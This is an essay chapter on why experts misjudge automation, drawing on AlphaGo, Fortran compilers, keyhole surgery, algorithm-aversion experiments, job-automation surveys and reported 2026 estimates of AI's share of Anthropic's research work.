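Human players now need a handicap against the strongest Go programs. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone head start against KataGo, one of the strongest current programs. He lost the first game, as Lee Bok-jin (2026) reported in *Ten Years after Lee Sedol*, an article in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. He won the second with a strategy he had prepared for more than a month, according to Jeong (2026) in *Ten Years after AlphaGo, Humans and AI Meet Again*.

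Programs have taken over part of what the best players did, which was to find new ways to play, but they have not replaced professionals in tournaments. Lee, who retired in 2019, told the South Korean newspaper Financial News that finding new ways to play had been the point of his career (Yeon 2026, *I Too Lost My Job to AI*). He said he could not hope to show others the way once he had to study and follow AI himself.

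### Exponential growth bias

People underestimate growth that compounds. For their 1975 paper *Misperception of exponential growth*, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, which leads to roughly 22,000. Adding the last year's increase five times gives only 613. In such tasks it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

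The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found a similar error in household finance. Their 2009 article used American surveys that asked people what they would expect to repay on a loan and what interest rate those repayments implied. Nearly everyone gave too low a rate. For example, someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $1,200 in twelve equal monthly instalments pays interest of about 35 percent a year, not 20 percent, because the debt shrinks each month while the charge stays the same. Stango and Zinman attribute the error to a general tendency to treat compound growth as linear. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households.

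Something similar happened in a forecast of the Lee match. The forecaster who reported the crowd's 55 percent on Good Judgment Open had started from the ratings and calculated a 10 percent chance for the October version. He then "generously" added 5 percentage points for improvement before March. Going from 10 to 15 percent takes only about 80 Elo points, less than a seventh of what AlphaGo gained. Gaining 120 points roughly doubles a player's odds of winning, so AlphaGo's odds against Lee doubled about once a month between October and March. The forecaster later raised his estimate to 25 percent, but only because he thought the crowd was likely to be wiser than he was.

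Most people have this bias, however, so it cannot by itself explain why practitioners would do worse than anyone else. It would lead amateurs, computer scientists and the general public to underestimate progress too, and in this case many of them did. The enthusiasts who were polled favoured Lee almost as strongly as the professionals did. DeepMind's staff had internal test results, but Chris Maddison, a member of the team, told Nina Haikara that "no one expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did".

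Professional skill may nevertheless make a shared bias more damaging. Someone who knows exactly how strong the October version was starts at one game in ten, adds too little for improvement, and ends up confidently wrong, while a person with little knowledge of Go has no firm starting point and may settle near even odds. That could explain why the Good Judgment Open crowd came closer than the man who did the calculation. This is weak evidence, because 55 percent is also roughly what people would answer if they had no idea, and a single match cannot show which group forecasts better in general.

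A simpler explanation is that the professionals had almost no data on how fast AlphaGo was improving. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants saw five values and misjudged where they were heading. The professionals had one set of games from one date, whereas mathematicians judging AI today can compare a long series of models on public tests. A few forum members did try to work out a trend. One had heard, on what he admitted was weak evidence, that AlphaGo had played at about amateur 3-dan level early in 2015, and he put it at about 9 dan in October. He wrote that it would crush Lee 5–0 if it kept improving at that rate, and that he would bet on it to win 3–2 even if it levelled off.

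Other members had sensible objections. One pointed out that the two versions might have run on very different machines. Another noted that adding hundreds of processors had raised AlphaGo's rating by only 28 points, and took this as a sign that the program had reached a plateau. The observation about hardware was correct, but DeepMind was making the program stronger in other ways.

People who learned something about how AlphaGo was made became less sure that a human would win. Hajin Lee moved to even odds after hearing more about the program, and Lee Sedol lowered his expectations after Google's presentation. In his interview with Yeon, Lee Sedol said the problem in 2016 was that he knew too little about AI and had not prepared enough. He added that after the match, AI had developed faster than he expected.

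## Judging by the standards of the craft: early compilers and keyhole surgery

Go professionals and Go programs are judged by the same measure, winning, but most trades have no single measure. Practitioners tend to care about what is hard to do well, while the people who pay may care more about the total cost or how soon they can go back to work. In the 1950s, programmers judged compilers by how fast the resulting programs ran. In the 1980s, surgeons judged keyhole surgery largely by how well they could see and reach the organ. Both groups found real faults but missed advantages that fell outside the measure they used.

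### Why programmers doubted "automatic programming"

A computer carries out only machine instructions, each of which does something small, such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place in memory to another. Before 1954, programmers wrote almost everything as machine instructions or in assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. A compiler lets a person write a formula instead, such as X + Y, and translates it into machine instructions. The computer can then run the result repeatedly without translating it again. An inefficient translation still gives the right answers, but it uses more instructions than necessary and wastes machine time.

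Most of the larger systems then called "automatic programming" made the computer imitate, step by step, an imaginary one with more convenient instructions, rather than translating formulas. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), John Backus, who led the IBM team that built the Fortran compiler, writes that the early systems slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten. Most of the running time went on floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers together, because computers then had to build each such operation from many simpler ones.

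Programmers concluded that efficient programming "was something that could not be automated". They also knew from their own work how much ingenuity it took to organise the loops in which a program repeats the same steps on different data. Some promoters had made the field look foolish by advertising systems with almost human powers of understanding. Customers who looked closely found programs that did clerical tasks, had many exceptions and were hard to use.

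In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus calls these programmers a "priesthood". He writes that they welcomed simple aids that spared them drudgery but considered it foolish and arrogant to think a mechanical process could write an efficient program. His main example is the reception of the first compiler for algebraic formulas, which Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at MIT by January 1954. A 1954 article on MIT's programming systems gave it less than three of its 28 pages, and a newsletter that regularly reported on uses of the computer the compiler ran on did not mention it between October 1954 and January 1956.

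Backus blames the priesthood for this neglect, but there are simpler explanations. Laning and Zierler's compiler made programs run about ten times slower, partly because their computer had very little memory when they began, and it worked on only that one machine. Backus notes that an elegant system for a one-of-a-kind computer could remain obscure while a clumsy one for a popular model spread. He also led the Fortran project, and he calls his impressions "definitely biased". He admits that for years he told the wrong story about where Fortran's ideas came from, until he saw a copy of a letter he had written in 1954. Some evidence from the time does support his explanation. Two authors complained in 1954 that many professional users "strongly opposed the use of decimal numbers" because they thought instructing a machine was no job for the uninitiated.

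### What Fortran delivered

Backus proposed the project to his manager in late 1953. The compiler was for the IBM 704, a new computer whose built-in floating-point arithmetic made the task harder. On earlier machines, this arithmetic was slow enough to hide other inefficiencies. The 704 did it about ten times faster, so any other waste in a compiled program would show. Backus and his colleagues believed customers might well reject a compiler whose programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. They therefore put most of their effort into making the compiled programs efficient and little into designing the language.

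Looking up numbers in a table is one example. Suppose a table has K rows and the computer stores it column by column. To find the number in row I and column J, the computer can work out its address from I and K × J, which requires a slow multiplication. But along any row, each number lies exactly K places from the one before, so a good programmer added K to the last address instead. The Fortran compiler also replaced the multiplication with an addition wherever a loop changed I or J in regular steps. It moved some calculations out of loops so that the computer did not repeat them. The 704 had three index registers, small stores that hold addresses for quick use. To decide which addresses to keep in them, the compiler simulated the program and estimated which parts would run most often.

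Work that had felt like invention to programmers was, at least in this area, a set of rules with many cases. The number of cases grew exponentially with the number of dimensions in a table, so the team limited tables to three dimensions. Backus recalls that the compiler often astonished him and his colleagues by making changes they would not have thought of as programmers.

None of this was certain in advance. In a report of November 1954, the team suggested that Fortran programs would run in about the same time as hand-written ones, a claim Backus says they based more on faith than on knowledge. That winter, he and two colleagues gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered a 704. Most listeners were sceptical, especially about efficiency, and offered almost no suggestions. The team was wrong about other things. It thought the compiler was about six months from completion, and it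 kept thinking so until the release in April 1957, more than two years later. The 1954 report also said that Fortran should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", so the first version had only weak checks for errors.

The team was right about efficiency. Backus writes that Fortran programs competed with hand-written ones and often beat them, and that no later compiler optimised programs as well until the second half of the 1960s. He was judging his own team's work, but customers' behaviour supports him. In April 1958, a year after the release, a survey of 26 sites with a 704 found that more than half used Fortran for most of their problems, and almost all used it for some. By that autumn, Fortran was producing more than half of the instructions for about 66 of the machines at some 60 sites. Fortran eventually accounted for nearly all of the computing at GM Research, according to the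 *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* from a 1978 conference on the history of programming languages.

### Running speed and the rest of the bill

The programmers' measure left out the cost of the programmers. Backus estimates that a computer centre in 1954 usually spent at least as much on them as on the computer, and that debugging took a quarter to a half of the computer's time. If programmers and machine each cost $100 and debugging takes half of the machine's time, $150 of the $200 goes on writing and correcting programs, leaving $50 for producing results. That share of three-quarters matches Backus's highest estimate.

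These figures make it possible to calculate how slow compiled programs could be before the employer lost money. Let P be the cost of programmers, D the cost of machine time for debugging and R the cost of the runs that produce results. If a compiler halves both P and D, it saves (P + D)/2. The employer comes out ahead as long as the programs run no more than s times slower, where

s = 1 + (P + D) / 2R

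The table gives s at 1954 prices, and then at lower machine prices with programmers' pay unchanged.

| Price of machine time | Debugging takes half of machine time | Debugging takes a quarter of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1954 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Half as much | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| A quarter as much | 5.5 | 3.8 |

By this calculation, systems that ran programs five or ten times slower would have lost money on a centre's ordinary mix of work in 1954. The programmers who rejected them were therefore right by their employers' standards as well as their own. The exception was a program that would run only once or twice, for which R is tiny and speed hardly matters. That may be why many of the eighteen sites with an IBM 701 used Speedcoding, a clumsy earlier system by Backus. Programs half as fast as hand-written ones would have saved money at some centres and lost it at others, so the team reasonably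 feared that result.

The table also shows what programmers missed by looking only at speed. As machines became cheaper, employers could tolerate slower programs, so speed was bound to matter less each year even if no compiler improved. That was much easier to foresee than the success of Fortran's optimisation, and Backus treated it as obvious. Programmers who knew exactly how slow compiled programs were and how fast they were improving would still have expected the crossing too late if they ignored the changing prices.

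When Aaron Finerman asked at the 1978 conference why Fortran had spread so quickly, Backus answered that "mainly it was economics". But Finerman described himself as having been a sceptical manager when Fortran was spreading. The doubters included people responsible for costs, so narrow professional standards cannot fully explain the doubt. Managers and programmers had seen the same slow systems and exaggerated promises.

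Meeting the programmers' standard also made compiling slow. Many users of Fortran II, released in spring 1958, complained about how long it took to translate a program. The optimisation was wasted while they were still looking for mistakes. Backus repeatedly urged those in charge of Fortran to build another compiler without optimisation for that stage, but he could not persuade them.

### Removing a gallbladder through small holes

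According to Tang's (2020) history, *Technological Change in "Ordinary Medicine"*, open gallbladder surgery required a cut of three to six inches, up to a week in hospital and as much as seven weeks of recovery. In keyhole, or laparoscopic, surgery, the surgeon works with long instruments through three or four half-inch cuts and watches the inside of the abdomen on a screen. The picture comes from a laparoscope, a thin telescope that usually carries a camera. Patients return to normal activities within one to seven days. Keyhole surgery is only partly a replacement technology, because it replaced one of the surgeon's skills and still needed a surgeon. But surgeons had to give up seeing and touching the organ directly, and learn new movements for the most common operation in general surgery.

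Surgeons were trained to expect little benefit from smaller incisions. *A History of Cholecystectomy* (Anwar and Pappas, 2026) reports that surgeons taught that incisions heal "side-to-side, not end-to-end", which some took to mean that the length of a cut did not affect recovery. Many also believed that a larger opening gave a surer diagnosis or a better technical result. Nearly every patient had a large cut, and for decades nearly every patient also had a tube through the nose into the stomach and bed rest, so surgeons could not easily tell which of these caused the long recovery. Not everyone accepted the old teaching, and in the 1980s some surgeons were already removing gallbladders through much smaller open incisions. Once keyhole surgery had shown how quickly patients could recover, hospitals began to send open-surgery patients home sooner too.

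Erich Mühe, head of surgery at the county hospital in Böblingen, Germany, performed the first keyhole gallbladder removal on 12 September 1985. He presented his results to the German Surgical Society in April 1986 and to a regional society in Cologne that October. Reynolds (2001), in *The First Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, reports that listeners were sceptical, the response was weak, and the national society left the lecture out of its published proceedings. Litynski (1998), in *Erich Mühe and the rejection of laparoscopic cholecystectomy (1985)*, says that surgeons ignored the idea. Papadia (2026), in *The Pioneer, the Reprimand, and the Surgical Innovation Framework We Ignored*, says that the society formally reprimanded him. In April 1992 the same society gave Mühe its Anniversary Award, and its president called the operation one of the greatest original achievements of recent German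 medicine.

The award makes the doubters of 1986 look worse than they were, because most of Mühe's operations differed somewhat from the one surgeons later adopted. In his first six, he filled the abdomen with gas and watched through his instrument, much as surgeons do now. For the next 88 patients, he went in through a single cut just under the ribs, without gas and without watching through an optical instrument. A French surgeon, Philippe Mouret, performed the first gallbladder removal with a video camera in 1987. Surgeons had a serious reason to object to operating without a view of the organ, and the method that later became standard gave them that view.

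### Benefits that everyone could see

Keyhole surgery spread rapidly in the United States after October 1989, when two Nashville surgeons, Eddie Reddick and Douglas Olsen, showed videos of it at the annual congress of the American College of Surgeons. They offered training courses at the same meeting, and every place filled quickly. Anwar and Pappas put the keyhole share of American gallbladder removals at 80 percent by 1992, and Tang puts it at 80 percent or more in both the United States and Canada by 1993.

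Patients drove much of this. Newspapers and advertisements told them about the new operation, and they asked for it by name. Gallbladder removal was a large part of a general surgeon's income, so surgeons who did not learn the technique risked losing referrals. In surveys, most surgeons gave clinical advantages and the wish to keep up to date as their reasons, although no randomised trial had yet shown an advantage. The first to do so appeared in 1992, by which time such trials had become hard to run because patients would not accept a chance of receiving the old operation.

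University hospitals adopted keyhole surgery more slowly than others. *Laparoscopic and Robot-Assisted Hepatic Surgery*, a historical review, reports that some major American university centres prohibited it, and that early critics wanted to confine the gallbladder operation to specialised centres. *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives* says academics worried about safety, long-term results and whether other surgeons could repeat the pioneers' successes.

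The worry about safety was justified. In March 1990 an editorial in the *American Journal of Surgery* warned that without restraint and proper training, the operation would cause more "catastrophic complications or even death" (quoted in *Surgical societies seek control of the "laparoscopic revolution"*, Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons). The worst common accident was damage to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. In 1993 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health put the rate at up to 1 in 200 patients for keyhole surgery, against 1 in 500 for open surgery. This means up to three more injuries for every 1,000 patients, some of them severe or fatal. But patients without complications might recover up to six weeks sooner.

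### Which faults would pass

Surgeons in 1990 could hardly have learned the injury rate from their own work. A surgeon who removed 50 gallbladders a year would injure a bile duct about once in four years at the higher rate and about once in ten years at the lower. By a standard calculation, a randomised trial would need roughly 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The shorter recovery, however, was obvious after a few operations. The benefit therefore met Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition (stable cues and quick feedback), but the harm did not.

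Pooled records could reveal patterns that a single surgeon was unlikely to see. In 1991 the Southern Surgeons Club, a group of American surgeons, published results from 1,518 keyhole operations in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Bile duct injuries occurred in 2.2 percent of the first 13 patients each surgical group treated, and in 0.1 percent of later patients. At the first rate, about one group in four would injure a duct in its first 13 patients. The later rate was at least as low as that of open surgery. The participants were keen early users who reported their own results, so the figures may make the operation look safer than it was, but the pattern suggested that much of the harm came from inexperience and that better training could prevent it.

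The 1990 editorial had called for that. Its forecast was conditional, like those of the two Go professionals who said what would happen unless AlphaGo improved, and it proved correct. New York State's health department set training requirements for the operation, and surgical societies published their own. Injuries became rarer but have not disappeared, and surgeons' organisations still run programmes to reduce them. The practitioners who were wrong either treated the early injuries as a permanent feature of the operation or rushed to perform it as if there were none.

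When a new method has a fault, it helps to ask what is causing it. If the cause is inexperience, the fault should become rarer as the same people repeat the work, which can be checked in records within a year or two. If the cause is a known shortcoming of the equipment, the date of the equipment's replacement may already be public. The early automatic programming systems were held back by slow arithmetic, an equipment problem that the IBM 704, announced around May 1954, would fix. That same month, Backus and a colleague posed as an open question whether a compiler could then match a good programmer, which could be settled only by building one. A programmer in 1954 could sensibly have given Fortran an even chance, but it was a mistake to be sure that it would fail.

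Papadia, a surgeon, thinks the German society was both wrong and right about Mühe, who had done what he claimed but had operated on many patients without the planned, staged testing that surgeons now expect. In 2009 researchers published a scheme for such testing, called IDEAL, which follows a new operation from its first patients through wider trials to long-term monitoring. Surgeons can use it to tell temporary faults from lasting ones, but they often don't. Papadia and his colleagues later reviewed unconventional operations for obesity and found that only 6 of the 52 studies published since IDEAL had registered their plans in advance. More than 10,000 patients had undergone new kinds of bypass outside any transparent programme of research.

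### Customers who need less

Clayton Christensen, whose work on disk drive makers also produced the S-curve study described earlier, argued that a whole firm can be misled in a similar way by listening to its best customers. His account in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) begins with firms that made 14-inch drives for mainframes, the largest computers of the 1970s. Mainframe makers wanted drives that held 300 to 400 megabytes. The first 8-inch drives, from around 1980, held 10 to 40, so mainframe makers had no use for them. New firms sold the small drives to makers of minicomputers, who valued their size. The small drives then improved faster than the mainframe makers' needs grew, until they were good enough for mainframes too. Two-thirds of the established firms never brought out an 8-inch drive, and every maker of 14-inch drives was eventually forced out of the industry.

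In Christensen's account, a rival does not have to match the established method if customers need less than that method provides. In the earlier example, a rival that started at 20 took 6.6 years to catch up with an established method that started at 100. If customers need only 60 today, and their needs grow as fast as the established method improves, the rival satisfies them after about 4.5 years. A practitioner who waits for the machine to equal her own best work would expect the change two years too late, even if she had the rate of improvement exactly right.

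Neither compilers nor keyhole surgery fits Christensen's account closely. Fortran's builders set out to satisfy the most demanding programmers from the start, because they thought nobody would use it otherwise, whereas Christensen's newcomers begin with undemanding users and work their way up. In surgery, customers pulled the trade towards the new method, although the operation did spread first outside the leading institutions, as in Christensen's account. Sood and Tellis also found that few inferior newcomers were cheaper, which is another reason to treat his account as describing one way forecasts can go wrong and not as a general law.

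### When people see a machine make a mistake

Programmers had seen automatic systems perform badly and did not expect the next one to do better. Experiments suggest that this reaction is common. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how well business students had done on their course from information in the students' applications, which a statistical model also had. Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were, some saw the model's predictions, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether to be paid for their own accuracy or the model's over the next ten students.

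In the five studies, which also included a task about airline passengers, human predictions had 15 to 97 percent more error than the model's. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat a human, who made up 83 percent of the people who saw both the model and a human make predictions. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen its predictions, and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

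People do not distrust algorithms from the outset. When Logg and colleagues (2019) reused the airline task without showing participants how accurate the model had been, 66 percent preferred the model's estimate to their own. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people in a range of settings split about evenly when choosing between a person and an algorithm. The effect Dietvorst and colleagues identified is mainly a loss of trust after people see an algorithm make errors, and it may be possible to reduce it. Their *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers even slightly.

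These results should be applied to practitioners with care, because the participants were mostly students and online workers and the model never improved. The participants misjudged a model that was already better than they were, whereas a programmer who gave up on a system that ran ten times slower had judged its current performance correctly. The experiments are more relevant to how practitioners behave after that first judgement. If seeing errors lowers confidence in machines more than in people, practitioners who have tried a bad early version may be slow to try a later one, and so not notice that their opinion is out of date. The experiments did not test this. Visible failures also do not always put people off, since publicity about botched keyhole operations did not stop most surgeons and patients from choosing keyhole surgery.

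In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 online participants. Each person estimated a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. They then received advice and could revise their answers. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The online participants gave the advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight in both cases, and with algorithmic advice their forecasts were less accurate than those of the amateurs. Since they discounted human advice too, this looks more like confidence in their own judgment than a dislike of machines. The advice for one of the three forecasts was poor, so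 ignoring it was not always a mistake.

Confidence in their own judgment affects non-experts too. In the airline experiment, 88 percent of those choosing between the model and another participant chose the model, compared with 66 percent of those choosing between the model and themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues had found a similar difference between two of their studies, and suggested that people may resist an algorithm more when it could replace their own forecasts.

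## Why people exempt their own occupation

Workers tend to exempt their own jobs when they forecast automation. In surveys, many more people expect machines to take over human work in general than expect a machine to take over their own job.

### What the surveys asked

In June and July 2015 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 2,001 adults by telephone. Smith (2016), in *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation*, reports that 65 percent expected robots and computers to "definitely" or "probably" do much of the work of humans within 50 years. Of the 1,100 respondents with jobs, 80 percent said their own job or occupation would definitely or probably exist "in its current form" in 50 years.

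Pew asked everyone the first question but only workers the second, so the two figures describe different groups. The breakdown by employer suggests that about 60 percent of workers also expected machines to do much of human work, so at least 40 percent of workers must have held both views. *Americans believe the threat of job automation is real* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) said people thought their own jobs "definitely safe", which overstates the result, since only 36 percent chose "definitely" and 44 percent chose "probably".

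Two surveys from 2025 asked about AI in particular. YouGov polled more than 4,500 adults in the United States, Britain, India and Brazil for Udemy, which sells online courses. Among Americans, 72 percent were worried about AI's effect on the economy and 47 percent about its effect on their own job (Digital Watch, *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves*). The consultancy Irrational Labs surveyed 767 people who use a computer for more than half of their working day. Of these, 8 percent thought AI would replace them, 14 percent thought it would replace their colleagues, and 29 percent thought it would replace workers in other industries (Berman, Daly and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Workplace*).

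| Survey | Answers about other people's work | Answers about one's own job |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, United States, 2015 | 65% expect machines to do much of it within 50 years | 18% expect it not to exist in its current form in 50 years |
| Digital Watch, United States, 2025 | 72% worry about the economy | 47% worry |
| Digital Watch, Britain, 2025 | 70% worry about the economy | 39% worry |
| Berman and colleagues, 2025 | 29% expect AI to replace workers in other industries, 14% colleagues | 8% expect AI to replace them |

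### Comparative optimism

Berman and colleagues attribute their result to two biases. One is comparative optimism, which they call optimism bias. They cite the psychologist Tali Sharot, who wrote that people underestimate their chances of divorce, a car accident or cancer. The other is the better-than-average effect, in which people overestimate their abilities compared with other people's. Together, these biases may lead a translator to believe that machines will take work from translators, but not from her, because she thinks she is better than most other translators.

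It is hard to show that any one person is too optimistic, because some people really do face a lower risk, but the error can be seen in a group. Suppose ten colleagues do the same work and a machine will replace two of them. If all ten judge their own risk accurately, their estimates will average 20 percent, the rate for the office. If they instead estimate 20 percent for the office and an average of 5 percent for themselves, the two figures cannot both be right.

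This test works when people estimate risks, but not when they only say what they expect to happen. If the ten colleagues each have a 20 percent risk of being replaced, all of them can correctly say that the machine probably won't replace them and that it will replace somebody in the office. A survey would then find that everybody expects a colleague to be replaced but not themselves, even though nobody is biased. For this reason, Berman and colleagues go too far when they call the gap between 8 and 29 percent "mathematically impossible". Their respondents may also have been right that AI threatened some other industries more than their own.

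The other surveys have similar problems. Someone can worry about the economy because of prices, taxes or her children's prospects while her own job is secure. An occupation can also survive while machines do much of its work and it employs far fewer people, as farming has. None of the three surveys measures comparative optimism cleanly. A better survey would ask each worker to estimate the chance that AI will replace her within ten years, and the chance that it will replace a typical person in her occupation in that time.

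### The hidden parts of a job

Part of the gap may be reasonable, because people know their own work in more detail than outsiders do. A patient sees a radiologist's report but not the old scans she checked first or her call to the surgeon about an unclear shadow. The patient will therefore think the job is easier to automate than the radiologist does, and the radiologist will be better informed. The radiologist may underestimate a lorry driver's job in the same way, since it can include loading, paperwork and arguing about delivery slots.

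If this explains the gap, people's expectations for others are too high, and their expectations for themselves may be about right. Someone who knows that outsiders overlook much of her job has reason to suspect that she does the same with theirs. Berman and colleagues found a sign that people overestimate how much others use AI. About 28 percent of respondents thought other people used AI every day, but only 15 percent said they did so themselves.

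Inside knowledge explains less of the gap between people's answers for themselves and for their colleagues, because colleagues mostly do the same kind of work, with the same hidden parts. That gap, 8 versus 14 percent, is small, and the plural "colleagues" may account for some of it, but it is the part of the result that looks most like a bias.

Workers' inside knowledge covers their job as it is now, but Pew asked about its form 50 years later. The programmers who doubted Fortran knew every hidden part of their work. Fifty years later, many more people worked as programmers, but few still wrote machine instructions by hand. A programmer in 1957 could have been right that there would still be work for her and wrong that her job would exist in its current form.

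In Pew's survey, 41 percent of manual workers thought their jobs would definitely exist in their current form, compared with 23 percent of managers. Yet 17 percent of manual workers worried about losing their jobs to machines soon, versus 5 percent of other workers. These answers are compatible, since a packer can lose her job while others keep working as packers. The same group can therefore look complacent or anxious, depending on whether they are asked about their occupation or their own job.

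People's judgments about their own jobs may depend on how well they know the technology, as well as how well they know the work. Respondents who used AI regularly were more concerned about losing their jobs to it, and Berman and colleagues conclude that experience with AI reduces the bias. But people whose tasks suit AI are likely to use it more and also have more reason to worry, so the survey cannot separate the two explanations. The consultancy's report recommends getting employees to use AI, and the consultancy also advises companies on how to do this.

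### AI researchers on their own job

AI researchers know both their own work and the technology well, so ignorance is a poor explanation if they exempt their own occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied.

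The researchers asked when it would become feasible to automate certain jobs, so the answers are capability forecasts. Some respondents gave the years by which the chance of feasibility would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, while others gave the chance of feasibility within 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. They published the job results by the region where respondents earned their first degree.

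| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 years | 11 years | 10 years |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All jobs | 131 | 169 | 104 |

Respondents expected their own job, AI research, to be automated in 80 to 124 years, compared with 10 to 13 years for truck driving. They expected surgeons' work to be automated decades before their own.

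The longer dates are rough. Respondents from Asia put the automation of AI research 109 years away and of all jobs 104 years away, which is impossible because AI research is one of those jobs. Dates more than 50 years away also depend partly on the shape of the fitted curve, because respondents who gave chances for 10, 25 and 50 years gave none for later dates.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran a similar survey in October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They offered $50 to researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, 15 percent of those they reached. To keep the survey short, each person answered a random selection of the questions. A group of 774 answered about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last that machines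 could fully take over.

The researchers sorted the answers by the American government's classification of occupations. The largest category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. "Life, Physical, and Social Science" had 77, health care 56, management 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media 39.

This is weaker evidence of self-exemption than it sounds. The 91 answers equal only about 12 percent of the number of people in that group. The category covers programmers and mathematicians as well as computer scientists, so respondents whose answers fell in it were not always naming their own job. Respondents had also just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have put that job in their minds or led them to think of a different one. But the two largest categories together cover most of scientific research, the kind of work respondents do and admire.

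### Does AI research come last for a good reason?

AI researchers could have either of two reasons other than bias for predicting that their own job will be automated close to the date when machines can do every job. Designing machines that can do any job may require nearly every mental ability that other jobs require. And if machines could do AI research, they could speed up work on automating everything else, so the remaining jobs might follow soon after.

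The 2016 answers do not fit that. Most respondents answered a different question, about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents from Asia gave this a 50 percent chance of happening within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. Since AI research consists of tasks, machines should be able to do it by then. Yet the date for AI researchers came 79 years later in Asia and 50 years later in North America. Respondents also did not seem to expect automated research to lead quickly to the automation of all other jobs. In Europe and North America, the date for all jobs came 45 to 51 years after the date for AI research.

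The wording of the questions explains at least part of this. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for when machines could do every task was 2047, and the forecast for when they could do all occupations was 2116. These two events sound nearly the same, yet Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years between the forecasts in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. They do not know why, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents thought through examples before answering the questions about occupations. Some may have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Others may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the 2023 questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

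Forecasts also depended on how people gave their answers. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of machines being able to do all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Forecasts for the automation of all occupations also moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were about fourteen months apart. An answer such as "2140" should therefore not be treated as a firm belief.

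However, wording cannot explain the whole exception, because the questions about truck drivers and AI researchers were worded the same and the answers still differed by a factor of six to twelve.

When the 2023 survey asked about tasks, AI researchers still expected their own work to be automated later than most, but by a much smaller margin than when it asked about occupations. They expected machines to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years, two years after wiring a new house. Only two of the 39 tasks came later, both in mathematics. This order fits the innocent explanation fairly well, since they expected machines to be able to do every human task in 24 years. Respondents seem to have been less inclined to put the automation of their own job in the next century when they thought about a particular piece of work.

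### What happened at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from about 1 percent early in the year. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports these figures, which use a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude worked with people on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and explains its measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

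This does not settle when machines could do the whole occupation without help, which was the question in the 2016 survey. The respondents' even-odds dates, which fall between 2096 and 2140, could still be right if supervising the work and choosing its aims prove very hard to automate. The share could also rise more slowly from here, because a small gain in ability can turn many tasks at once from ones Claude helps with into ones it leads, and only harder tasks may be left after that.

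The estimate is better evidence against the argument that AI research must be almost the last job to be automated. Claude came to lead a quarter of one company's research without being able to stock a shelf or operate on a patient. Much of AI research consists of programming, running experiments and reading the results, all on a computer, so a large part of it does not seem to require the ability to do every other job.

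An internal experiment at Anthropic suggests that choosing what to try next, which a researcher might call the hidden part of the job, is not safe from automation just because outsiders rarely see it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. The experiment covers only one company and one kind of decision.

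An outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supports the view that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and its tentative view that AI help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

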